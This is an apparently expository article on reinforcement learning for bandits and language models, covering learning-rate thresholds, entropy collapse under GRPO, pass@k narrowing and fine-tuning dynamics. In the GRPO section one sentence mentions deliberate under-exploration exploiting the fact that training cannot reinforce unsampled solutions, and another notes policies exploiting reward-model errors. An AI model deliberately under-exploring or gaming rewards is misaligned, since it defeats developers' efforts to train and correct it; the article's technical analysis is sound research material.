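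The next step is to show that the policy draws the best option infinitely often. Suppose it does not, and consider the worst of the options that it does draw infinitely often. The policy's average reward eventually exceeds that option's reward, so the option's score tends to fall and cannot rise without limit. The best option's score also stays bounded, because the policy draws it only finitely often. The ratio of the worse option's probability to the best option's is therefore bounded, which is impossible if the policy keeps drawing the worse option and stops drawing the best. So the policy must keep drawing the best option, and similar reasoning shows that the best option's lead in score over every other option grows without limit.

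The theorem still holds at high learning rates, but "eventually" can be longer than any practical training run. At a learning rate of 100, if two options start with equal scores, a single reward of 1 puts their scores 100 apart. The unrewarded option's probability is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the policy would need more than 10⁴³ rounds on average to try it.

*Small steps no more* simulated a choice among four options with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, running each learning rate ten times for a million rounds. At rates of 1 and 10, every run came within about a millionth of the best possible average reward. One run at a rate of 100 and three at a rate of 1,000 ended far from it. The other runs at these two rates finished much closer to the optimum than those at the lower rates. A high learning rate therefore speeds up convergence once a run is near the optimum, but makes a long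 delay before that point more likely.

### How small the learning rate must be for low regret

A method can succeed in almost every run and still have high expected regret. In the example with a learning rate of 1, suppose the first option always gives a reward of 1 and the second always gives 1 + Δ. The probability that the policy draws only the first option for T rounds is about 0.53/√T, and each such run has a regret of ΔT. These runs alone add about 0.53Δ√T to the expected regret, even though each would recover if it continued. At a learning rate of 10, their contribution grows roughly as T^0.95, which is nearly linear.

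Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, identify a sharp learning-rate threshold for two options, proportional to the gap Δ between their averages. With noisy rewards, a learning rate below the threshold always gives logarithmic regret, while a rate above it can make regret grow as a power of T in some problems. A developer who wants logarithmic regret with a constant learning rate therefore needs to know or estimate the gap, which is unknown at the start. Baudry and colleagues show that with K options, the learning rate must also shrink in proportion to 1/K to avoid this faster growth.

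A problem with more than two options can require a much smaller learning rate. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) replaces separate rounds with continuous random motion that has the same average movement and variance. Lattimore believes this is a close approximation but does not prove it. In his hardest case, two options are nearly equal and all the others are worse than the best by 1. The learner may easily reject the bad options, but it effectively settles on one of the two good ones at random.

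The averages of the update explain how this happens. The score of an option changes on average in proportion to

π(a) × (its average reward − the policy's average reward).

Suppose the best option averages 1, the second 0.99 and all the others 0. By chance, the policy has come to pick the best option with probability 0.2, the second with probability 0.3 and the others with a combined probability of 0.5. Its average reward is then 0.497. The best option's score rises in proportion to 0.2 × 0.503, or 0.101, and the second option's in proportion to 0.3 × 0.493, or 0.148. The best option falls further behind because the second has a higher probability and both are much better than the others.

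When the bad options have nearly disappeared, the average update favours the best option again. For example, if the best option has probability 0.4 and the second has 0.6, the policy's average reward is 0.994, so the best option's score rises and the second's falls. But by then one of the two may already have nearly all the probability. If it is the second option, the policy has to solve a two-option problem from a very bad starting point, with tiny updates.

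From an even start and without noise, the best option would stay ahead. With noise, the outcome depends on whether the early random differences are larger than the effect of the true gap, Δ. Both grow at the same exponential rate while the bad options are disappearing. The random differences are proportional to the square root of the learning rate, and the effect of the gap is proportional to Δ, so chance mostly determines the outcome when the learning rate is well above Δ². Leaving constants aside, if the gap is 0.01, the learning rate would have to be around 0.0001 to prevent this, compared with 0.01 in a problem with two options.

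Lattimore proves that expected regret in this case is linear in the chosen number of rounds, n, if the learning rate is above a multiple of Δ² and there are enough options. Simulations with separate rounds and a gap of 0.002 show the same behaviour. This behaviour does not seem to occur with only one bad option.

In *Small steps no more*, the problem and the learning rate are fixed, and the number of rounds goes to infinity. In Lattimore's result, the number of rounds comes first, and the problem must have at least a multiple of log(n/Δ) options. For a problem with a fixed number of options k, his theorem therefore applies only up to about

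n = Δ e^(k/C)

rounds, where C is a constant. Beyond that point, the method has time to recover, and Lattimore notes that it does eventually learn. The two theorems are therefore compatible. A developer with a fixed budget of training rounds has more use for the one about finite time.

### Guarantees for a finite number of rounds

Lattimore also proves positive results. A second paper, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026), returns to separate rounds and gives a guarantee for learning rates up to

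Δ_min² / (120 Δ_max log(nk)),

where Δ_min and Δ_max are the smallest and largest gaps between the best option and an inferior one. At such a rate, expected regret is at most a constant times k log(n) log(k) divided by the learning rate. The proof shows that, with high probability, the score of the best option never falls more than 1 below that of an inferior option. The policy therefore never has to recover from a very bad position.

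For 10 options, gaps between 0.1 and 1, and a million rounds, the largest permitted learning rate is about 0.000005. Even if the unspecified constant is only 1, the upper bound on regret is about 60 million, while the most any learner could lose is 1 million. The bound would fall below the largest possible loss only after roughly 100 million rounds, though the method may do much better in practice.

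This result also appears to conflict with one by Baudry and colleagues, who show that with a learning rate above roughly 3.3/(k − 1), regret grows at least as fast as n^(2/3) on some problems with gaps of at least 0.5. With many options, Lattimore's limit can permit a higher rate than this and still guarantee much slower growth. Lattimore explains that the result of Baudry and colleagues applies to a fixed learning rate as the number of rounds goes to infinity, whereas his result requires a smaller rate for a longer run.

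Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits in Diffusion Environment*, remove this dependence in continuous time. They prove that the method eventually finds the best option at any constant learning rate, as in *Small steps no more*. They also guarantee logarithmic regret if the learning rate is below

2Δ/(k s)

for every inferior option, where Δ is its gap and s is the larger of its reward variance and that of the best option. This threshold falls in proportion to 1/k, as Baudry and colleagues had conjectured, and with the gap itself instead of its square.

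The higher threshold and Lattimore's case of linear regret can both be true, because the limit on regret that Jia and Ouyang prove includes a constant that grows exponentially with the number of options. In the problem with 10 options, gaps between 0.1 and 1, and a variance of 1, their threshold is 0.02. At a learning rate of 0.01, the constant alone is about 4 × 10¹⁴, so a learner could lose the maximum possible amount in every round for hundreds of trillions of rounds without exceeding the limit. Lattimore's case needs enough options to make the constant larger than the total possible loss. Jia and Ouyang describe his lower limit on regret as logarithmic, but for this case his theorem gives linear regret.

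### Tables of options and shared weights

All these theorems about gradient learners apply to tables of options, in which each option has its own score. Some extend to problems with several situations, but each combination of situation and option still needs a separate score. None covers a neural network, whose weights affect many outputs at once. *Small steps no more* leaves that case to future work.

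A table that keeps a separate score for each answer is not a realistic model of a language model's choices. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token answers, too many for a learner to try them all. A language model uses the same weights for all its answers, so it can learn about answers it has never produced from ones it has. But sharing weights can also create traps that a table does not have.

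Suppose three options share a single weight w, with scores of −w, 0 and w. They always pay 0.8, 0 and 1, so the third is the best. The update is

w ← w + αR(x − x̄),

where x is −1, 0 or 1 depending on the option drawn, and x̄ is the average of x under the current policy. With w = 0 and a learning rate of 1, drawing the first option moves w to −0.8. From there, the average update makes w more negative still, because moving towards the third option would first shift probability to the middle one, which pays nothing. Even gradient steps without any sampling noise would then lead to the first option and a reward of 0.8.

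With sampling, the policy can also get stuck permanently. If it draws the first option t times and never draws the third, the middle option's probability falls in proportion to 1/t, as in a table. Since the scores are evenly spaced, the third option's probability falls in proportion to 1/t². The sum of the third option's probabilities over all draws is then finite, so the policy may never draw it. Starting from w = 0, the chance of this is about 29 per cent. With three separate scores and the same rewards, the policy would eventually find the best option with probability 1.

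Sharing a weight is not always harmful. If the three options had rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1 instead, with the same learning rule and shared weight, the rewards would rise in the same order as the scores do when w increases. The average update would then favour the third option from any starting value of w.

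## Exploration in the reinforcement learning of language models

In reinforcement learning, a language model explores only by sampling from its own policy. In mathematics and programming, developers usually sample several answers to each problem and check them with a program, which might compare the final number with the known solution or run tests on the code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, recommends such checks wherever the task allows them. The alternative, a learned reward model, is only an approximation, with errors that the policy can learn to exploit.

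### Learning from a group of answers

The most common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the other answers to the same problem. If rᵢ is the reward of answer i, the answer's *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The policy gradient update uses the advantage in place of the reward, with the same value for every token in an answer. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 1 of 16 answers is correct, the correct answer has an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect.

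If all 16 rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) names this as a basic limitation of the method, since training stalls on problems for which the model samples no correct solution. A solution with probability p appears at least once in a group of 16 with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

If each sample has probability p of containing a particular solution, the chance that at least one of 16 samples contains it is 81 per cent when p is 0.1, but only 1.6 per cent when p is 0.001. If training visits a problem ten times, with 16 samples each time, and the policy does not change between visits, it has about a 15 per cent chance of finding the rarer solution. Deliberate under-exploration relies on the same limitation, which is that training cannot reinforce a solution the policy never samples.

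A group of 16 correct answers also has no effect. Unlike the gradient bandit without a baseline, GRPO therefore stops updating the policy on problems the model always solves.

Before that point, however, training can favour one correct solution over another. Suppose a model gives one correct solution with probability 0.3, another with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. If each of these three options has its own score, each score again changes, on average, in proportion to the option's probability times the gap between its reward and the policy's average reward. That average is 0.4, so the first solution's score rises in proportion to 0.3 × 0.6 and the second's to 0.1 × 0.6, a third as fast. Dividing by the standard deviation changes only the speed. If these average updates continue until wrong answers make up 1 per cent, the first solution's probability rises to about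 0.95. The second's rises to about 0.12 and then falls to 0.04, although that solution is always correct.

### Why entropy collapses

*Policy entropy* measures how spread out the model's choices are. For one token, it is

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all possible tokens and p is the probability of each. With two equally likely tokens, H is 0.69, and with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.06. Developers usually track the average over all tokens in the sampled answers.

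During training, this average often drops steeply at first and then drifts towards zero, which researchers call *entropy collapse*. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights. Its entropy started at about 0.25, roughly the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.93 and 0.07. Most of the drop came in the first 50 steps, and entropy was soon nearly zero.

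The best-known explanation comes from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. For a policy with a separate score for each token, a small policy gradient step with learning rate η changes the entropy by approximately

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log p, p·A),

where A is the token's advantage. The covariance is positive if the tokens that the update favours are mostly ones that the model already considered likely.

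Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and only one leads to a correct answer. If the likely token is correct, the covariance is 0.036 (without dividing the advantage by the standard deviation), and entropy falls. If the unlikely token is correct, the covariance is −0.036, and entropy rises by the same amount. A pretrained model's likely tokens are correct more often than its unlikely ones, so the first case tends to dominate. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive through most of training.

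They also fitted a rule that links performance R to entropy:

R = −a·e^H + b,

where a and b are constants for a given model and task. Performance rises as entropy falls and cannot exceed b − a, its value when H is zero. On this account, a model buys performance with entropy and stops improving when it runs out. The rule describes runs in which developers did nothing to preserve entropy, so it leaves open whether preserving it would raise the ceiling.

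Xu and colleagues look at the same process token by token. They estimate whether the update for each sampled token will raise or lower entropy, and add up the two groups separately. In ordinary GRPO, the decreases outweighed the increases, most strongly in the first 50 steps. Their remedy rescales the two groups. If D is the total estimated decrease in a batch and I the total estimated increase, they set

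λ = (D − I)/(D + I),

then multiply the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the entropy-lowering ones by 1 − λ. For example, if D is 3 and I is 1, then λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5. The estimate treats each token's score as independent, which is not true of a real network.

### What the remedies achieve

The oldest remedy adds a bonus for entropy to the training objective. A second adjusts *clipping*, which is meant to keep training stable by limiting how far one batch can move a token's probability. With the usual upper limit of 20 per cent, a token that starts with a probability of 0.01 is pushed no higher once it reaches 0.012. The limit mainly restrains unlikely tokens, since a token at 0.9 cannot rise by 20 per cent. "Clip-higher" raises the upper limit to 28 per cent. In mathematics training, *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*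 (2025) found that removing the upper limit raised entropy, while removing the lower one reduced it. The choice of clipping limits can therefore cause or prevent some of the collapse in entropy.

Cui and colleagues instead target the few tokens with the highest covariance. Their Clip-Cov method ignores the gradients of a small number of these tokens, while their KL-Cov method penalises changes to the tokens' probabilities (*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, 2025). *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of the training library verl, reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0 per cent for a model with 7 billion weights and 6.4 per cent for one with 32 billion. On two years of the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the larger model gained about 15 per cent.

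Xu and colleagues compared several methods on six mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO makes eight updates from each batch of answers, so the later updates use answers from an outdated policy. The strict version makes only one update per batch. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 21.2 before training.

| Method | Policy entropy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Collapses | 45.5 |
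| GRPO, strictly on-policy | Collapses | 50.1 |
| Entropy bonus | Grows out of control after about 400 steps | 47.8 |
| Clip-higher | Falls less, but oscillates | 49.8 |
| Balanced entropy flow | Stable | 52.4 |

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov scored 50.7 and 50.5. Strict GRPO scored 4.6 points higher than ordinary GRPO, although its entropy collapsed just as quickly. Balancing the entropy flow added another 2.3 points, so most of the improvement came from something other than preventing collapse. The researchers also chose each method's best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmarks, which makes small differences less reliable.

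Another remedy, used in *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is to give the entropy bonus mainly to positions where the model is uncertain between plausible tokens. On five benchmarks, replacing GRPO with this method raised a small model's majority-vote accuracy from 35.5% to 41.6%, but its single-answer accuracy only from 30.3% to 32.7%. *GRPODropout* (2026) finds that leaving some sampled answers out of the update can also reduce collapse, without changing the form of the objective.

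### Whether training finds new solutions

If GRPO learns only from answers that the model already produces, it may make known solutions more likely without finding new ones. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the probability that one sampled answer is correct, so pass@16 is the chance that a training group of 16 contains a correct answer.

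A model can improve on pass@1 and get worse on pass@k. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves one problem with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.02. Training changes these to 0.9 and 0.0001. Average pass@1 rises from 0.16 to 0.45, but pass@256 falls from nearly 1 to 0.51, because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 256 attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, mainly in Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. In another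 run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell.

A correct final number can be a lucky guess, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems the models solved. On one school mathematics benchmark, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. The researchers also argue that the base model already contains the trained model's ways of reasoning, because it assigns them high probability. They checked these probabilities on only two problems, so this is much weaker evidence than the pass@k curves.

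Several obvious explanations for the narrowing failed. Sampling 32 answers per problem in training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still did better in the end. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's did not close the gap either. Adding a *KL penalty*, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting policy, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, though one might expect it to protect the base model's variety.

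Yue and colleagues did find that *distillation* raised pass@k across the whole range of k. In distillation, a student model learns from solutions that a stronger model has written, so it does not have to sample them itself. The result fits the view that limited exploration causes the problem, although the stronger model's solutions also differ from the student's own in other ways.

By contrast, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training on a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones. A curriculum could plausibly avoid the zero-signal case. Suppose a solution requires three steps, each with an independent probability of 0.1, so that the whole solution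 has a probability of 0.001. If training on easier problems first raises the probability of each step to 0.5, the probability of the whole solution rises to 0.125, and the share of groups that contain it rises from 1.6 to 88 per cent.

More recent measurements are mixed, and even ordinary GRPO sometimes raises pass@k. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on school mathematics. Its pass@32 rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on Countdown, a different task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. But across three models and six tasks, GRPO fell below the starting model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. When they trained a fourth model on harder mathematics, its average pass@32 on competition problems rose slightly, from 77.4 to 78.0. The gains at k = 32 show that narrowing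 does not always occur at the numbers of samples people are likely to use, but they do not refute Yue and colleagues, whose curves sometimes crossed only at much larger k.

In late 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still described it as debated whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities. Its title offers a middle position, that reinforcement learning adds a few decisions the base model would not make. This would fit earlier work, cited in *GRPODropout*, in which updating only the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy matched or beat updating all of them. With a few decisions changed, a model could routinely complete a solution that the base model almost never completes.

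The disagreement also depends on what counts as new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce the right solution given an astronomical number of samples. The claim that a base model can already solve a problem is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of samples, k. By their measure, a model that improves from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in two has not solved anything new, but the improvement matters greatly to a user who cannot check 1,000 answers. The evidence best supports the conclusion that much of the gain in these experiments comes from making reachable solutions more likely, though training can also change which solutions are reachable.

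### Entropy as a guide to performance

In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights on the same 8,000 problems with six methods, including GRPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, and found that the order of the methods by entropy did not match their order by accuracy. If collapse worked like a greedy learner's lock-in, models that kept more entropy should generally have done better. A method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the larger model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0 to 71.0. On average over five benchmarks, the best method for the smaller model was Clip-Cov, which had one of the lowest final entropies, and the best for the larger model was KL-Cov.

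One reason is that wrong answers had higher token entropy than correct ones. In a comparison on the same questions, this difference appeared at all 12 endpoints and was statistically clear at 10. Training that removes wrong answers therefore lowers entropy even if it leaves every correct method in place. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* offers the same explanation for the fall in entropy under genuine rewards.

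Yu and colleagues measured the loss that matters more by grouping correct solutions by their mathematical strategy. The effective number of strategies is e^H, where H is the entropy of the choice among them. Two equally common strategies count as 2, and two strategies split 90 to 10 count as 1.38. Every trained model for which they report a figure lost some of this breadth, keeping between 84 and 99.9 per cent. These losses were smaller than in the earlier simple example with two correct solutions, where the same measure falls to 67 per cent.

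Entropy was also relevant. GTPO, whose entropy collapsed fastest, kept the fewest strategies and had the lowest pass@64 at both model sizes. On MATH500, the smaller model's pass@64 was 85.6 after GTPO, compared with 92.8 before training. Very low entropy may therefore reduce the share of problems a model can solve in many attempts without lowering its single-answer accuracy. The study used one random seed and one model family, and its link between strategies and pass@64 rests on five or six methods at each size.

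In the same experiments, the larger model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8 per cent accuracy on MATH500 to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps. Its answers ran to the length limit and rarely contained a final result. Since almost every answer failed, most groups had equal rewards and gave GRPO no learning signal. A model can therefore get stuck writing long, useless answers as well as repeating a narrow set of good ones.

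### Searching in the weights

Ba and colleagues compared GRPO with *evolution strategies*, which explore in a different place. This method makes many copies of a model, adds random noise to the weights of each, and measures how well the copies perform. If εᵢ is the noise in copy i and zᵢ its standardised score, the update is

θ ← θ + α · average(zᵢ εᵢ),

where α sets the step size. The weights move towards the noise of successful copies and away from that of unsuccessful ones, without any calculation of gradients through the network.

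Different copies can find different solutions. Suppose one copy solves a problem with probability 0.8 and another never does. One answer from each gives an 80 per cent chance of success, while two answers from a single model with the average probability of 0.4 give 64 per cent. The group of copies has this advantage, but Ba and colleagues prove that the updated model retains it only under further conditions.

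Both methods received equal amounts of computation. Evolution strategies used 32 noisy copies of the model per update, and GRPO used 8 answers per problem. The first three models were trained on school mathematics and tested on six tasks. The fourth was trained on harder mathematics and given four competition-style tests. Each cell in the table lists the scores before training, after GRPO and after evolution strategies.

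| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 42.9 / 41.5 | 80.2 / 79.9 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 47.1 / 45.9 | 78.6 / 77.0 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 61.0 / 59.6 | 83.0 / 81.5 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 52.9 / 49.9 | 77.4 / 78.0 / 78.9 |

Evolution strategies had the highest pass@32 for every model, and GRPO had the highest pass@1. Two of the six tasks for the first three models are multiple choice, and pass@32 is a poor measure of reasoning on these tasks because random guessing among four options already gives a pass@16 of 99 per cent. Removing the two tasks does not change the order of the three methods on average pass@32 for any of the three models.

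Like GRPO, evolution strategies move the weights in whatever direction improves the reward now. On average, their basic update follows the gradient of a smoothed version of the same objective. Greedy steps in the weights are therefore not enough to explain GRPO's narrowing, and how a method samples also matters. However, evolution strategies may have narrowed the models less partly because the models learned less. For Qwen2.5-7B, evolution strategies slightly lowered pass@1.

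### How far collapse resembles greedy lock-in

The main similarity between the greedy learner and the language model is that both get feedback only on the options they try, so a good option can go untried indefinitely. The greedy learner usually abandons an arm because of an unlucky estimate. This is not a problem for a language model scored by a reliable checking program, which gives the same answer the same score each time. The model can still fail by never sampling the right answer, which is closer to how policy gradient methods with a high committal rate fail.

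Language models also start differently from the greedy learner in the theorems, which tries each arm once. That is impossible with billions of answers. Pretraining partly compensates by concentrating the model's first samples on plausible solutions, and Yue and colleagues show how many correct solutions the pretrained model already reaches. But pretraining also leaves some solutions with almost no chance of being sampled, before any reward has lowered their probability.

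Because a model's answers share weights, the probability of an answer depends on more than its own rewards. Ba and colleagues found that training Llama with GRPO on school mathematics raised its pass@32 on Countdown but lowered it from 47.6 to 43.0 on HotpotQA, a test of factual questions. Training on one task can therefore make answers to another more or less likely, even if those answers were never sampled during training.

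Designers can also counter collapse directly, but their usual tools are cruder than UCB's bonus for rarely tried arms. An entropy bonus rewards any spread of probability, even over useless tokens. A KL penalty pulls the model back towards its starting policy, whether or not that policy can produce the missing solution.

Lock-in most resembles the greedy learner's when nothing outside the model checks its answers, because the model acts on its current best guess and the results only confirm it. Some methods train a model without known solutions by rewarding answers that agree with the majority of the group. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse a simple version with n possible answers, in which each answer's reward is its current probability and an extra term of strength c pulls the policy towards equal probabilities. If c is below 1/n, training almost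 always ends with the answer that was most common at the start, right or wrong.

A strong enough bonus for rare answers can prevent this. For groups of G answers dominated by one leading answer, Hwang and Hwang calculate that the bonus needs a coefficient above 1/log(G − 1), or 0.37 for groups of 16, if it is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A bonus added after the division needs a coefficient two to three times as large. In a test on MATH500 with a small mathematics model, a bonus added before the division prevented collapse and raised pass@32, but lowered pass@1. They also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike keeps their probabilities in the same order, so it can keep a correct minority answer among the samples but cannot make it the majority answer. A program that checks answers can make it the majority answer if it turns up in enough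 groups.

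## Updates: what one gradient step changes

When Ba and colleagues trained a Llama model on school mathematics, its score on a test of factual questions fell. The greedy bandit algorithm can't have this side effect, because each reward changes only one arm's average. Each correction is also complete immediately, since the new average already includes all of that arm's rewards. A gradient step in a network can change outputs it was not meant to change, and it may raise the loss before later steps lower it.

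### From one input to another

Let f(x) be a network's output for the input x, and suppose that training uses the loss ½(y − f(x))², where y is the correct output. The gradient of this loss is −(y − f(x))∇f(x), where ∇f(x) lists how fast the output rises with each weight. A step with learning rate η therefore changes the weights by

η (y − f(x)) ∇f(x).

For a small step, the output for another input x′ changes by approximately the inner product of ∇f(x′) with this change in the weights:

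change in f(x′) ≈ η (y − f(x)) ∇f(x′)·∇f(x).

A gradient step on x changes the model's output on x′ by the learning rate times the error on x times the inner product of the two outputs' gradients with respect to the weights. This inner product is the kernel K(x, x′) from the theory of nonparametric teaching. It is large when the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way.

When a table stores each arm's estimate as a separate number, the gradient of an estimate is 1 for its own number and 0 for every other, so the inner product of the gradients for two different arms is zero. If the learning rate on an arm's nth trial is 1/n, the step moves the estimate to the average of that arm's rewards. The greedy algorithm's averaging is therefore gradient descent with all cross terms equal to zero.

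Suppose a learner estimates each option's value as a weighted sum of two features, and three options have the features (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (1.6, 1.2). If the first option's estimate is too low by 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, a gradient step on that option adds 0.5 to the first weight. The three estimates then rise by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. If they all started at zero, a greedy learner would switch to the third option without ever having tried it. A greedy learner that keeps a separate estimate for each option in a table never switches to a different option because of a good result.

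A learner with shared weights can still be greedy. The greedy learner of Slivkins and colleagues also revises its estimates of arms it hasn't played, but it does so by refitting a model to all its past rewards each time. A plain gradient step uses only the current example, so it can make a correct estimate for another option wrong. If the estimate of 0 for the option with features (0.8, 0.6) was correct before the step, it is now off by 0.4.

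For a model that outputs probabilities, Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive a corresponding formula:

change in log π(y | x′) ≈ −η A K G.

G is the difference between the model's current probabilities for x and the correct answer. K contains the inner products between the gradients of the scores for x′ and those for x. A converts changes in the scores into changes in log-probabilities, which affect one another because the probabilities must add up to 1.

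Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with a small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. A step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of "4" for other images of 4s, but also for similar-looking images of 9s. It hardly changes the output for images that look very different. Over many steps these effects add up, and the network assigns images of 4s a noticeably higher probability of being 9s.

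### When the kernel stays fixed

In a linear model, the gradient of the output is the list of features, so the kernel never changes, but in a network the gradient usually depends on the weights. If the output is the product of two weights, uv, its gradient is (v, u) and the kernel is u² + v². In the earlier example with the loss (1 − uv)², the kernel is 0.0002 at the start, when both weights are 0.01, and about 2 at the end, when both are close to 1. For the same error, a step therefore changes the output about 10,000 times as much at the end as at the start, which is why the loss barely moved for the first 10 steps.

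Very wide networks behave more like linear models. Suppose the output is the sum of a million products uᵢvᵢ, divided by 1,000, and each weight starts at a size of about 1. Gradient descent can then raise the output by 1 while moving each weight by only about 0.0005, so the kernel, which is the average of uᵢ² + vᵢ², hardly changes. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) summarises the general result that the kernel stays constant throughout training in the limit of infinite width but may change at finite width. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) states that the weights must also start at suitable values and the learning rate must be small.

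A teacher who knows the kernel can calculate the side effects of every example before training starts if the kernel is fixed, but has to measure them again during training if it changes. Ren and Sutherland rely on a condition between these two cases, that the *relative* influence of one example on the others stays roughly stable. This condition would still hold if every entry in the kernel doubled. They report experiments that support it for the digit network and for language models.

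### Side effects in fine-tuned language models

To test their account on language models, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned (trained further) models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion weights. They drew 5,000 training examples from each of two public datasets. Each example contained a question, a preferred response and a less preferred one. In the first experiment, the models learned only from the preferred responses. For 500 of the questions, the researchers also tracked the probabilities of several other responses every 25 updates.

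| Response to a training question | Its probability during training |
|---|---|
| The preferred response | Rises throughout |
| The preferred response to another training question | Rises throughout, but more slowly |
| A rephrasing of the preferred response | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The less preferred response | Rises slightly, then falls |
| A random English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls |
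| The preferred response with its words shuffled | Falls throughout |

Ren and Sutherland explain these changes by two opposing pressures. Learning a response also raises the probability of responses the model treats as similar, which to some degree include any ordinary English sentence. But the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1, so raising one pushes the rest down. As the model's error on the preferred response shrinks, the upward pressure on similar responses becomes weaker than the downward pressure, and their probabilities fall. Shuffled words get almost no upward pressure, so their probability falls from the start.

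The probability of the response to another training question keeps rising because the model also learns that response directly, from a different prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain some hallucinations, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with facts or phrases from the answer to another. The measurements fit this explanation, but they track the probabilities of prepared responses, not how often the models made such mistakes in their own answers.

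A second experiment used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the less preferred one. When the responses were prepared in advance, almost every response the researchers tracked became less likely, including the preferred one. The probability moved to the tokens that were already most likely under the model. Their total log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

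Suppose a softmax policy gives three options probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, and a gradient step pushes down the least likely one. With a learning rate of 1, that option's score falls by 0.99, while the other scores rise by 0.9 and 0.09. The new probabilities are about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The middle option loses more than half of its probability, although the step was meant to push down only the least likely one. Ren and Sutherland call this shift of probability toward the most likely option the *squeezing effect*.

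Shared weights do not cause the squeezing effect, because it occurs even in a table of scores. The effect is weaker if the option that training pushes down was fairly likely beforehand. Ren and Sutherland therefore trained a model on both the preferred and the less preferred responses before applying DPO. After four passes of DPO, this model's answers beat those of an ordinary DPO model in 69 per cent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60 per cent of those judged by Claude.

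Other researchers have since applied the analysis to models that take images as well as text (*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, 2025) and to models that refuse harmless requests (*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, 2026). Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), describes an extension to GRPO.

Tomihari's analysis of reinforcement learning partly explains why policy entropy falls during such training. Part of the kernel is the inner product of the model's *features*, the internal numbers from which its last layer computes the scores. In two models with about 3 billion weights, the average cosine similarity between the features of different samples was 0.61 and 0.66, where 1 means they point in the same direction. If these inner products are never negative, this part of the update favours the sampled token above all others in every context, not just the one where it earned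 a reward. A reward then makes the model more confident in its usual choices across contexts. This doesn't show that entropy must fall, because the effect reverses for tokens with negative rewards and the argument leaves out the other part of the kernel.

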